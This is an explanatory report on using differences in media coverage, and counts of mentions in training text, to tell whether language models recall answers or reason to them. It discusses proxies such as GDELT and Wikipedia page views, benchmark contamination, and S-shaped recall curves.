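# Using differences in media coverage to tell recall from reasoning in language models

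## Why a correct answer does not show how the model reached it

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers and users judge them largely by their share of correct answers on tests of a few hundred or a few thousand questions. But a model can answer correctly either by working out the answer or by recalling it from the documents it learned from. Journalists write about some events thousands of times and about others hardly at all, so one way to tell recall from reasoning is to compare a model's accuracy on the two groups. The model should do much better on the famous events if it depends on memory, but not if it works from evidence in the question.

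### What a model takes from its training text

Models learn their general knowledge during pretraining. Developers take a huge body of documents, hide the next word or a word in the middle, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right word more likely. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) calls this self-supervised learning because the text, rather than human labelers, supplies the right answers. The documents are mostly public web pages and books. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what language models memorize, notes that developers do not always disclose which documents they use.

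A model's training text is the body of documents it learned from. Its exposure to a fact, a test item or a named person or place is the number of times that item appears in the training text, and the model is more likely to remember passages that appear more often. The training cutoff is the date after which little or no text entered the training. Without a search tool, a model cannot recall the outcome of an event after that date. Outsiders can sometimes narrow down the cutoff because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, a model that has learned of an event must have trained on documents at least as late as that event. But a model that has not learned of an event may still have trained on later documents. It may have no trace of a village fair in March because its training text ends in February, or because hardly anyone wrote about the fair.

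### Recall and reasoning in a single answer

Recall means producing an answer that the model stored during training. A model reasons when it derives an answer it had not stored, using the question and general knowledge or procedures. Xiao and Zhu illustrate the difference with a problem in which John is twice Mary's age and Mary will be 10 in three years. A model that merely associates "twice" with "10" may answer that John is 20, whereas one that works through the steps finds that Mary is 7 and John is 14.

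*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction, using "memorization" only for near word-for-word reproduction and "comprehension" for learned associations that survive a change of wording. It treats reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, where the problem determines which step comes next and when to stop. In this report, "recall" covers both word-for-word reproduction and stored facts that a model can restate in new words.

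A model can reach the same correct answer by deducing it, recalling it or making it up. Hartmann and colleagues imagine training text in which A is a student of B and B is a professor at university X, but no document mentions where A studies. A model trained on this text could answer "X" by deduction. If the text had also included A's CV, the model could have given the same answer without deduction. It could also have made up an answer that happened to be right.

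A single answer can also combine recall and reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin. The researchers identified internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) for Dallas, Texas and capitals. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. So the model took two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But each step drew on a stored fact, and the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route. Evidence this direct is hard to get, as their method gave them satisfying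 insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Shortcuts of this kind are common enough to make tests unreliable. One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to recall that she was born in 1984, then identify that year's host. But her name appears with "United States" so often that a model could answer correctly without using the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) judged 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset to be open to such shortcuts.

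A model can recall a procedure as well as a fact. If it recalls how to do long division and applies the method to two numbers that never appeared together in any document, it still derives the result, which counts as reasoning. Xiao and Zhu describe experiments in which a small network learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). At first it got every training sum right and almost every new one wrong. Much later in training it learned a general method, and its accuracy on new sums jumped to 100%. A test using only the training sums would have shown perfect scores both before and after that change.

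Written working does not reliably show how a model reached its answer either. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose written reasoning can be switched on and off. The models answered simple factual questions more accurately with reasoning on, even though there was nothing to derive. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with the repeated phrase "Let me think.", its accuracy on one test rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2%. Most of the rest came from the model writing down related facts, which made the right one easier to retrieve. Written working may therefore be an aid to memory. Conversely, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes solved maths questions with no written working, and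 the answers did not show whether the models had computed the solutions silently or seen them in training.

Models can reason. They have produced results that no text contained, including the November 2026 proof of a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2009. One of the conjecture's two proposers describes the proof in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). But researchers still need to find out how much of any particular score comes from recall.

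### Four things that training text may hold

Suppose a test includes the question of who won a town's mayoral election. The training text may contain the test question and its answer together, because somebody posted the test online. It may contain the answer in another form, such as a report that the new mayor took office in January. It may contain background on the town and the candidates, such as how the town voted in the past or what one candidate did before running. It may also contain a general method, such as how to turn a lead in the polls into a probability of winning.

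Contamination means that a model's training text contains test questions, their answers or the outcomes to be predicted. The posted test item and the report on the new mayor are examples. The background and the method do not count as contamination, and a model that combines them to reach an answer is doing what the test was meant to measure.

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) define contamination more broadly in *When Benchmarks Leak*, also counting any training on other questions from the same source as the test. Their experiments suggest a reason for doing so. They trained a version of the model Mistral on leaked test questions, three times each, and compared it with a matching version that had seen none. The tests were TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

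| Questions in the test | TruthfulQA, clean model | TruthfulQA, after the leak | MMLU, clean model | MMLU, after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaked questions themselves | 28.7% | 97.6% | 45.1% | 89.2% |
| Rewordings of leaked questions | 24.9% | 97.1% | 43.4% | 87.5% |
| Other questions from the same source | 26.9% | 86.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |

Rewording leaked questions barely reduced the benefit of the leak. Training on sibling questions raised scores by 59 points on TruthfulQA but only 7 on MMLU, so the case for Chai and colleagues' wider definition depends a good deal on the test. Nwadike and colleagues similarly argue that a model that has seen three school maths problems may have to reason about the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 can answer the next out of habit.

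The line between learning a reworded answer and learning a general method is least clear in programming. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", which are worded differently from a test item but similar enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. In a 1% sample of the pretraining data, plus all the data from later stages of training, they found duplicates for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. However, their definition is deliberately broad. It includes training problems that are more general than the test item but can be solved with the same algorithm, and some people would count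 learning from those as learning to program.

Recall is easier to tell apart from reasoning when the questions are about past events. A document either reveals who became mayor or it doesn't, and being good at reading polls is not the same as having seen the result.

### Two questions about past events

A researcher could ask a model about two elections held in the same month, well before its training cutoff. One was a presidential election in a large country, which the world's press covered for a year, and the other was a mayoral election in a small town, whose result two local papers reported. For each election, the researcher gives the model a final poll with the same number of respondents and the same narrow lead, and asks who won. If such polls are equally reliable in both places, the two questions are equally hard for anyone who has only the poll.

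A model that reasons from the poll should do about equally well on both, over many such pairs. One that recalls results should do better on the presidential races. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let the leader in the poll win 70% of the time, so that a model which always picks the leader scores 70% in both groups. Now let the model have stored the results of 60% of the presidential races and 5% of the mayoral ones, and follow the poll for the rest. Its scores become:

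- presidential races: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 88%
- mayoral races: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.70 = 71.5%

If *r* is the share of results that the model has stored and *a* is its accuracy from the evidence alone, its score is *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. This assumes that upsets are no better remembered than expected results. The gap between the groups' scores is then the difference in *r* multiplied by (1 − *a*), so recall is harder to detect when the evidence is strong. If poll leaders won 95% of races, the same difference in *r* would produce a gap of less than 3 points. The gap also reflects only the difference in recall between the groups. If the model had stored 60% of the results in both groups, there would be no gap even though it could recall most of the results.

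A model that reasons may still do slightly better on heavily covered events, because coverage includes background as well as results. A model's training text will contain far more about a president's party and past campaigns than about a mayor's, and the model could reason from that information. This is one reason researchers analyze many events with a regression, a statistical fit that can compare events before the training cutoff with events after it.

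The most direct test, which Hartmann and colleagues describe, would be to delete every mention of a fact from the training text, train the model again and repeat the question. A model that still answers correctly can derive the answer, while one that fails had been recalling it. But this takes several rounds of training and full access to the documents, which outsiders rarely have. The alternative is to look for a natural experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control assign exposure almost at random. Imagine two similar towns with similar elections, where one result came out on a quiet day and the other a few hours after an earthquake had filled the news. Nobody chose which town would get the coverage, and nothing about the towns determined it.

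The main condition is that the model would score equally well on both groups without the difference in exposure. The presidential and mayoral races probably don't meet it. Pollsters put more money and practice into national races, so the poll may be a better guide to the presidential result. A model that remembered neither result would then still do better on the presidential race.

Riddles show the same problem in real data. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles, which were probably in their training text, and 50.7% on new items, which probably were not. The authors suggest that the models retrieved the familiar answers from memory, which may well be right. But the new items also required a literal reading where riddles require an inventive one, and eight of the nine models still read more than a third of the new items inventively. If the models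 had been equally exposed to both kinds of item in training, the 34-point gap might have been smaller, but it is unlikely to have disappeared.

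## Measuring media coverage and checking it against training text

Outsiders can rarely count how often an event appears in a model's training text, so they estimate this exposure with a measurable proxy. Most proxies measure media salience, the amount of public coverage or attention that an event, person or fact received. A useful proxy rises and falls with exposure and has dates, so that researchers can exclude coverage from after the training cutoff.

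### News articles

GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) is a free database whose software scans news sites around the world every 15 minutes. It stores records of what each article reported, such as who did what to whom and where, with a link to the source but not the article's text. Researchers can count the articles that mention an event or the separate records of it. Every record has a time stamp, so they can end the count at a model's training cutoff.

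The records contain many errors. Three researchers checked 1,200 records from 2021 against the original articles for *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (2025). The participants and event type were right in about 56% of records from English articles and 53% of the others, even though the checkers counted incomplete entries as correct. The study also estimated that as many as 20% of records were duplicates, which it defined as records with the same participants, event type and place that fell within 24 hours of each other. That rule would also count two separate protests in one city on the same day as duplicates, so the true share may be lower.

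Newspapers also reprint each other's stories, and a raw count includes every copy. *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events* (Lugos and Gruppi, 2026) used GDELT to gather 126,602 articles for a study of 12 American shootings and disasters, and discarded near-identical texts before counting. Removing duplicates is probably right for estimating exposure too, since developers usually strip duplicate pages from training text, though some do so more thoroughly than others.

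GDELT leans toward American and English-language news. Ten countries, led by the United States, account for 51.7% of its event records, and Britain's Office for National Statistics warns that Western and especially US media seem overrepresented. This lean is a defect in a study of world affairs, but when estimating exposure it matters only where it differs from the lean of the training text, which for most large models also favors English.

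One way to judge how well GDELT matches training text is to compare it with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied 82% of the raw text for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) compares the two for the first half of 2023. Common Crawl's news collection held 103.9 million articles and GDELT 96.4 million, but they shared only 4,626 web domains, or 5.4% of the total. The real overlap is probably larger. In the published lists of the biggest sites, several Common Crawl addresses begin with "www." and none of GDELT's do, so an exact match would count one newspaper as two sites. Common Crawl's news collection also included a good deal of material that is hardly news, such as more than 92,000 pages from Nike.

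Kwak and An (2016), in *Two Tales of the World*, compared GDELT with another news archive, Event Registry, and found that the two drew on different outlets but agreed about which places were in the news. So GDELT may rank big stories correctly even if a model learned about them from other sites. It is less reliable for a mayoral race that only two local papers reported, because the count then depends on whether GDELT follows those papers.

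Some errors affect only particular dates. The part of GDELT that holds article-level records is empty for 1,665 consecutive 15-minute intervals between 14 June and 2 July 2025. Klimin (2026, *ReGKG-2025*) rebuilt 281,620 of the missing records from web archives, about 14% of the estimated original volume. The original files show no coverage of events in those weeks, even famous ones.

Media Cloud is an open archive of online news run by a nonprofit and two American universities. It held more than 1.8 billion stories by December 2025. As Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Media Cloud 2.0*, a search shows how many stories from chosen outlets contain given words on each day in a chosen period, and what share of those outlets' stories that day they make up. The share is safer for comparing years, because the number of stories in the archive changes over time. Media Cloud finds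 stories through the feeds that news sites publish, and only about half of the nearly 150,000 feeds on its list return valid data. Its coverage is best for the topics and regions that its team and partners study.

With either database, the researcher has to decide which articles are about the event. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of doing this on Media Cloud stories about disasters and terrorist attacks in early 2020. Paid annotators labeled which articles really discussed each event. A keyword search of headlines and opening sentences had an average F1 score of 79 out of 100, a measure that penalizes both irrelevant results and missed articles. The search did much worse for some events, and in one case only 21% of the articles it found were relevant. Using a language model to check a broader set of candidate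 articles raised the average to 94. Coverage also varied by language, with a median of 13 articles per event in English, 1.5 in Spanish and none in French.

Front-page placement is a cruder measure. A researcher records whether a newspaper put the story on its front page, or how long a news site kept it at the top. The date is certain for a printed paper, and the placement shows how important the editors thought the story was. But they judged it against the other news of the day, so a modest story may make the front page when there is little other news. A front-page story is also only one article, so its placement indicates exposure only if other outlets write more about front-page stories too.

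### Readers, searches and code

Wikipedia publishes daily view counts for each article, so a researcher can add up an article's views before any training cutoff. But these counts measure how often people read about a subject, not how much text about it a model could learn from. For example, a million people can look up an actor after a film comes out even if nobody writes anything new about her.

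Automated traffic also distorts the counts. Pew Research Center (2026) applied Wikipedia's bot filter and then dropped every article with a mobile share below 5% or above 95%, because such lopsided traffic suggests bots. It also excluded the article on Cleopatra, whose count rose because Google's voice assistant used her as an example query. The filters change too. NDTV reported that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reclassified its traffic for March to August 2025 after an unusual surge. Much of the surge in May and June had come from bots designed to pass as people.

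A single event can also have several articles. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of Tyre Nichols, whose killing and the protests that followed have separate articles. Counting only one underestimates the attention the event received.

Search interest, usually from Google Trends, reflects how often people search for a term in a given period. The public tool gives an index scaled to the highest point in each request, not the number of searches, so a village fair and a presidential election can both peak at 100 unless the researcher requests them together. Li and Shi preferred page views for this reason, and because Google limits the number of requests. A researcher can restrict search data to dates before a cutoff, but like page views, it measures people's curiosity about a topic rather than the amount of text about it.

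For software, researchers can count mentions on code-hosting sites such as GitHub, where each change to a file carries a date. A model may have trained on these mentions, so they are more direct evidence than page views, but copied projects inflate the count.

### Page views against actual training text

A few developers publish their training text, so researchers can check a proxy against actual exposure. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used OLMo, a family of models whose public training text contains 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they randomly drew 5,000 entities of each of five types: people, places, organizations, works of art and products. After removing ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, they counted how often each entity's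 names appeared in the training text. They kept the 200 rarest and 200 most frequent entities of each type, 2,000 in all.

The researchers compared these counts with Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when OLMo's training text ends. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means both measures put the entities in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Entities | People | Places | Organizations | Art | Products | Average |
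|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 of each type | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| The 200 most frequent | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| The 200 rarest | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Mozafari and colleagues describe the overall relationship as strong, but their sample contains only very frequent and very rare entities, which makes a high score easy to reach. A measure that separated the frequent half from the rare half and ordered the entities at random within each half would score 0.75. Page views can therefore separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they are a poor guide to the order among famous entities and almost no guide among obscure ones. Some of this weakness is expected because entities with similar counts are hard to rank. The study leaves out entities between the two extremes, where many test items would fall.

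The researchers also repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular and built a ranking from the answers. The larger model's ranking followed exposure slightly better than page views did across the whole sample (0.80 against 0.76) and clearly better among the rarest entities (0.31 against 0.10). But such a ranking depends on what the model remembers as well as on what its training text contained, so using it as the proxy to explain the model's accuracy would be partly circular.

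The relationship is much weaker in a broader sample. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared page views in 2024 with the number of times each entity's name appeared in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles. Over 35,868 entities, the correlation was about 0.34 on logarithmic scales and 0.35 by rank. These articles are not any model's full training text, and the sample is so small that ESPN and Dell Technologies appear only once each. Noise in such small counts lowers the correlation. For ordinary entities, the correlation between page views and exposure is probably between 0.34 and 0.76, but neither study shows where in that range it falls.

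Both studies also deal with things that have fairly fixed names. Events are harder to count, because a journalist can describe a flood in many ways without using the title of its Wikipedia article.

### Attention to news events and what models recognize

Researchers who can't see the training text can still check whether a proxy predicts what models know. Li and Shi measured this knowledge with a score called NameRank. They gave 36 models the name of an entity and a short description of it, and asked what they knew about it. Another model judged the answers and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that the answering model could not have guessed or taken from the question. An entity's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that earned credit. Invented people and tools scored 0.02 at most, so bluffing rarely earned credit.

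One part of the study covered 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. The researchers took candidates from Wikipedia's pages on those three years and from 32 pages that each cover one country in one year, such as "2021 in India". They kept events whose articles had at least 1,000 views in the first year, then sampled across regions and levels of attention. Recognition rose steadily with page views. In the least-viewed tenth of events, which typically had about 2,400 views, 61% of models recognized the event. In the most-viewed tenth, with about 3.3 million views, 95% did. Recognition was high even for the least-viewed events, but every event in the sample had its own Wikipedia article, so none was very obscure.

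The researchers split each event's total views into two factors to see what kind of attention mattered. The peak is the number of views on the busiest day, and the effective duration is the total divided by the peak. An event with 100,000 total views and 20,000 on its busiest day has an effective duration of five days. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between events) in the logarithm of the peak was associated with a rise of 12.7 percentage points in recognition, compared with 4.3 points for the same increase in duration. Peak alone explained 34% of the variation in recognition, and adding duration explained another 4.5%.

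Li and Shi conclude that recognition depends on how much attention a story got at its peak, not how long it lasted. They suggest that journalists write most when a story is at its height, while people who keep reading about it for months add little new text. This is plausible, but their figures suggest a simpler explanation, that peak predicts recognition better mainly because these events differed far more in peak than in duration. Total views, which give equal weight to a doubling of the peak and a doubling of the duration, explained 38.7% of the variation, the same as a regression that could weight the two separately. So a story that lasts twice as long seems to gain about as much recognition as one that peaks twice as high.

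Other examples in the study are better evidence that a large audience doesn't always mean a lot of text. A website that tracked US visa appointments had a peak audience of nearly a million people but a NameRank of 0.39. The programming project nanoGPT, with a far smaller audience, scored 0.78. People told others what the visa site did, but few wrote about it by name.

News counts from GDELT predicted recognition less well than page views did. Li and Shi searched GDELT for each event's name, and only 118 of the 258 searches returned any coverage. For those events, the number of articles explained 9% of the variation in recognition and correlated only 0.33 with page views. Li and Shi mostly blame the search, which required the literal name and missed articles that described the event in other words. Cai and colleagues similarly found with keywords that a crude search can make a count inaccurate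 even when the archive holds the right articles.

Models also recognized events from 2023 about 13 percentage points less often than events from 2021 with equal page views. People had had less time to write about the later events, and three of the models had training cutoffs in the last months of 2023. The page-view count covered a full year from the month the event began, so for an event in November 2023, most of that year came after these three models' cutoffs.

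### What a noisy proxy does to the estimate

Researchers use these proxies to estimate the salience slope, the change in a model's performance as media salience rises, holding other measured variables constant. If a proxy is only weakly correlated with exposure, the estimated slope will be too small.

Let *x* be exposure and *p* the proxy, both standardized so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Let *y* be the model's accuracy. Then:

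- accuracy: *y* = *βx* + *e*
- proxy: *p* = *ρx* + *u*

Here *β* is the true effect of exposure, *ρ* is the correlation between proxy and exposure, and *e* is everything else that affects accuracy. The proxy's error, *u*, is random, meaning unrelated to *x* and *e*. A regression of accuracy on the proxy estimates the covariance of *y* and *p* (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of *p*, which is 1. Because *e* and *u* do not vary with *x* or with each other, only *βx* and *ρx* contribute to the covariance, and the estimated slope is *β* × *ρ*.

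If accuracy rises by 10 points for each standard deviation of exposure, a proxy that has a correlation of 0.34 with exposure would give a slope of only 3.4 points. A correlation of 0.76 would give 7.6 points, and 0.10, the figure for OLMo's rarest entities, would give 1 point. A flat slope may therefore mean that the model recalls little, or only that the proxy is bad. Testing more events would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

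A researcher who knew the correlation could divide the estimate by it to recover the true slope. An estimate of 3.4 points implies a true slope of 10 if the correlation is 0.34, but 4.5 if it is 0.76. The shrinkage is worse without standardization. If the proxy equals exposure plus random noise, in the same units, the slope shrinks by the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.34 leaves about 12% of the true slope. Controlling for other variables can also increase the shrinkage. For instance, controlling for country size removes some of the real differences in exposure but leaves the noise.

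This assumes the errors are random. If GDELT misses many events in poorer countries, and those events are also harder for models to predict for some other reason, the errors correlate with accuracy and can make the slope too large.

Noise in the proxy causes a different problem when a researcher compares events before and after the training cutoff. A model can recall only the earlier outcomes, so a steeper slope of accuracy on coverage before the cutoff looks like evidence of recall. Suppose a model recalls nothing, but heavily covered events are easier to predict, so its accuracy rises by 5 points for each standard deviation of coverage in both periods. If the proxy's correlation with actual coverage is 0.76 before the cutoff and 0.34 after it, the estimated slopes will be 3.8 and 1.7 points, and the difference of 2.1 points would look like recall. If the proxy were instead worse before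 the cutoff, it could hide real recall.

Coverage measures could realistically be noisier in one period than in the other. For a model with a cutoff in the spring of 2025, GDELT's missing weeks and Wikipedia's surge of disguised bots would both fall mostly or wholly in the later period. Recent events have also had less time to collect page views. A researcher can reduce this last problem by counting coverage over the same number of days for every event. Thirty days would include most of the burst for sudden events, since Lugos and Gruppi found that coverage of the shootings and disasters they studied peaked on day 5 and returned to its normal level after day 10. A researcher can also measure coverage in two ways, such as article counts and page views, and calculate the correlation between them separately for each period. If the correlation drops sharply after the cutoff, at least one of the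 measures has probably become noisier, and a difference between the slopes may have nothing to do with the model's memory.

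## How repeated mentions in training text affect factual recall

When developers publish a model's training text, researchers can count how often the text mentions a fact instead of estimating this from page views or news articles. They can then see how recall changes as the number of mentions increases. This relationship is not linear, and any test that compares famous events with obscure ones relies on it.

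### Counting the mentions of one fact

The easiest method is to search the training text for the words of the answer. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did this in *NanoKnow* for 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. They searched 97 million educational web pages, the training text of a family of small models called nanochat, and retrieved the 100 most relevant pages for each question. For 73.9% of the questions, at least one of those pages contained the answer's words. When a language model then checked whether the pages answered the question, the share fell to 66.2%. For example, the right answer to one question about a basketball champion was "South Carolina", but the matching page only described another team's loss to South Carolina.

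Word searches also miss mentions. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that an article may call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team". Searching for the full name misses all three, while adding nicknames also returns passages about the city and the animal. As the researchers retrieved more passages, the share that mentioned the right entity fell to 84% for a search by official name and 27% for one that included nicknames and ignored capital letters.

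They instead counted linked mentions, using software that identifies which entity each phrase refers to from Wikipedia's hyperlinks, the surrounding words and earlier mentions in the same article. At least 97% of the passages it found mentioned the right entity. For most entities, it still found more true mentions than the word searches did. However, the method requires a lot of computation. Processing English Wikipedia alone took five days on eight powerful graphics processors, and Wikipedia contains about a thousandth as much text as the open model OLMo 2 trained on.

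Even a perfect count of an entity's mentions overstates how often a model saw any one fact about it. Many documents mention Florence without mentioning that the poet Dante was born there. Researchers therefore count how often the entities in the question and the answer appear together. Counting whole documents includes histories of Italy that name both for unrelated reasons. Counting single sentences, as Christoph, Ploner and colleagues did in *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), excludes most of those cases but misses facts stated across two sentences. It can also include sentences about a different fact, such as Dante's exile from Florence.

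A question can also refer to an entity by a name that is rare in the training text. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts each entity's mentions in two ways, once across all its names and once for only the name in the question.

### The first large measurements

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to compare such counts with a model's accuracy. They ran entity-linking software over five large collections of text, totaling 2.1 terabytes. They considered a document relevant to a test question if it contained both the main entity in the answer and the entity in the question that most often appeared alongside that answer entity. They dropped questions with no relevant documents, assuming the software had made a mistake.

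To check the method, the researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something useful, and 40% did not help. If those proportions hold generally, a count of 1,000 documents includes only about 330 that state the fact.

They then tested the open BLOOM models on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The largest, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000, an average gain of at least 10 points for each tenfold increase. Accuracy also rose with counts of the question entity alone or the answer entity alone. But among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, neither count predicted accuracy, which suggests that frequent mentions of an entity didn't help the model unless the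 text also connected it to the answer.

The researchers tested whether questions about obscure facts are simply harder, using Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that several people had answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. They scored one person's answers against those of four others and found that people did best on questions with few relevant documents. They suggest that questions about obscure subjects involve simpler facts and that the Wikipedia articles are shorter. Since the people had the text, the result shows that the obscure questions were not harder to understand, but not whether the facts were harder to remember.

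In a similar but more informative test on models, the researchers gave another open family, GPT-Neo, a paragraph containing the answer. Its accuracy also fell as the number of relevant documents rose, whereas it had risen when the models had to rely on memory. This reversal doesn't always happen. When Gu and colleagues gave nanochat models a passage containing the answer, the models still did somewhat better if the answer was common in their training text.

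To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters each. They trained the first on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages, and the second on C4 with some documents removed. To choose which documents to remove, they grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents, took 100 questions from each group and deleted every document relevant to any of them, about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the difference between them was small.

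This is good evidence that the documents produced the correct answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% removed, would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. The first model already got few obscure questions right, so removing their few documents could lower accuracy only slightly, even if those documents helped. More recently, *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents about a fact consistently helped models learn it and removing them consistently hindered learning, though some facts stayed unlearned after additions and others were still learned after removal.

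Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each TriviaQA question in their five text collections, and the rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. In studies by Mozafari and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, page views correlated much less strongly with actual training text. When a model's training text is secret, a count from a public collection is therefore probably a better proxy for the model's exposure than page views, as long as the collection covers the same dates.

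### Learning, forgetting and model size

Newer studies have tracked how models learn facts during training, using more accurate counts of how often the facts are mentioned. Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. For a model with a billion parameters, the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views or the number of passages that mentioned either entity alone.

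The researchers tested this model every 20,000 training steps on the facts that had come up since the previous test. The model learned a larger share of the frequent facts, but it also forgot a larger share of them. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that had come up more than 1,000 times, and learned 8% of those that had come up ten times or fewer. The higher rate of forgetting may be partly because the model knew more of the frequent facts and so had more to forget. The wording of the mentions may also matter. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had more mentions that named both entities rather than using a pronoun or a nickname.

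*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the link between how often a fact appears in the training text and whether the model recalls it emerged across languages in the first stages of training and grew stronger as training went on.

Gu and colleagues grouped their questions by the number of pages that answered them. The nanochat models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with 51 or more such pages as on those with one to five. When the search found no page that answered the question, one of these models was right only about 1% of the time. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such rise in accuracy, and the researchers suggest that they were too small to memorize the answers. But these models answered only about 2% of the Google questions correctly even when given a passage containing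 the answer, so the lack of a rise is weak evidence about memory.

Two of the studies appear to disagree about which facts larger models learn better. Christoph and colleagues trained four model designs on Wikipedia, each at roughly 200 million and roughly 400 million parameters, and gave them multiple-choice questions. On facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences, the larger version of each design did better, by 2.4 to 3.7 points. On facts with more matches, all eight models scored between 79% and 89%, and the larger version did better in only two of the four designs. By contrast, Gottesman and colleagues found that their larger models did better on facts that came up in at least 100 passages but hardly improved on rarer ones.

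### A floor, a rise and a ceiling

Both results make sense if recall follows an S-shaped curve. When a fact has few mentions, a model is unlikely to recall it, and a few more mentions make little difference. In the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in mentions raises accuracy by roughly the same number of points. Once the model recalls nearly every fact, more mentions barely help. Gottesman and colleagues' models answered only about 7% of all PopQA questions, so they recalled almost no rare facts and had room to improve only on frequent ones. Christoph and colleagues' models already recalled nearly all the frequent facts.

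A common formula for this curve is:

- recall = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(log₁₀ *n* − *m*)))

Here *n* is the number of mentions and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The model recalls half of the facts that have 10^*m* mentions, so a model that learns more from each mention has a lower *m*. Suppose two invented models both have a *k* of 2. The stronger model needs 100 mentions to recall half the facts (*m* = 2), and the weaker one needs 10,000 (*m* = 4).

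| Mentions in training text | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Weak model | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

Between 10,000 and 100,000 mentions, the strong model gains less than 2 points and the weak one gains 38. Between 10 and 100 mentions, the strong model gains more than the weak one. A researcher who tested the strong model only on major world events would find that its accuracy barely changed with the number of mentions, and might conclude that it was reasoning when it had memorized nearly every answer. The test therefore has to include events obscure enough that the model has forgotten or never learned some of them.

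Experiments with invented facts show the same leveling off. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models with 360 million parameters whose accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and leveled off after about 1,000. In ordinary text, the rise seems to continue longer, possibly because many of the documents researchers count mention the entity but not the fact.

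Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve that starts at the accuracy of a guess and rises more and more slowly, unlike the S-shaped curves in some other studies. For their best model, the predicted accuracy on a fact with *n* mentions is 1 − 0.88/(1 + *n*)^0.12, which gives 62% at 1,000 mentions and 71% at 10,000. But that model scored 85% on facts with at least 1,024 mentions, so the formula probably flattens too early.

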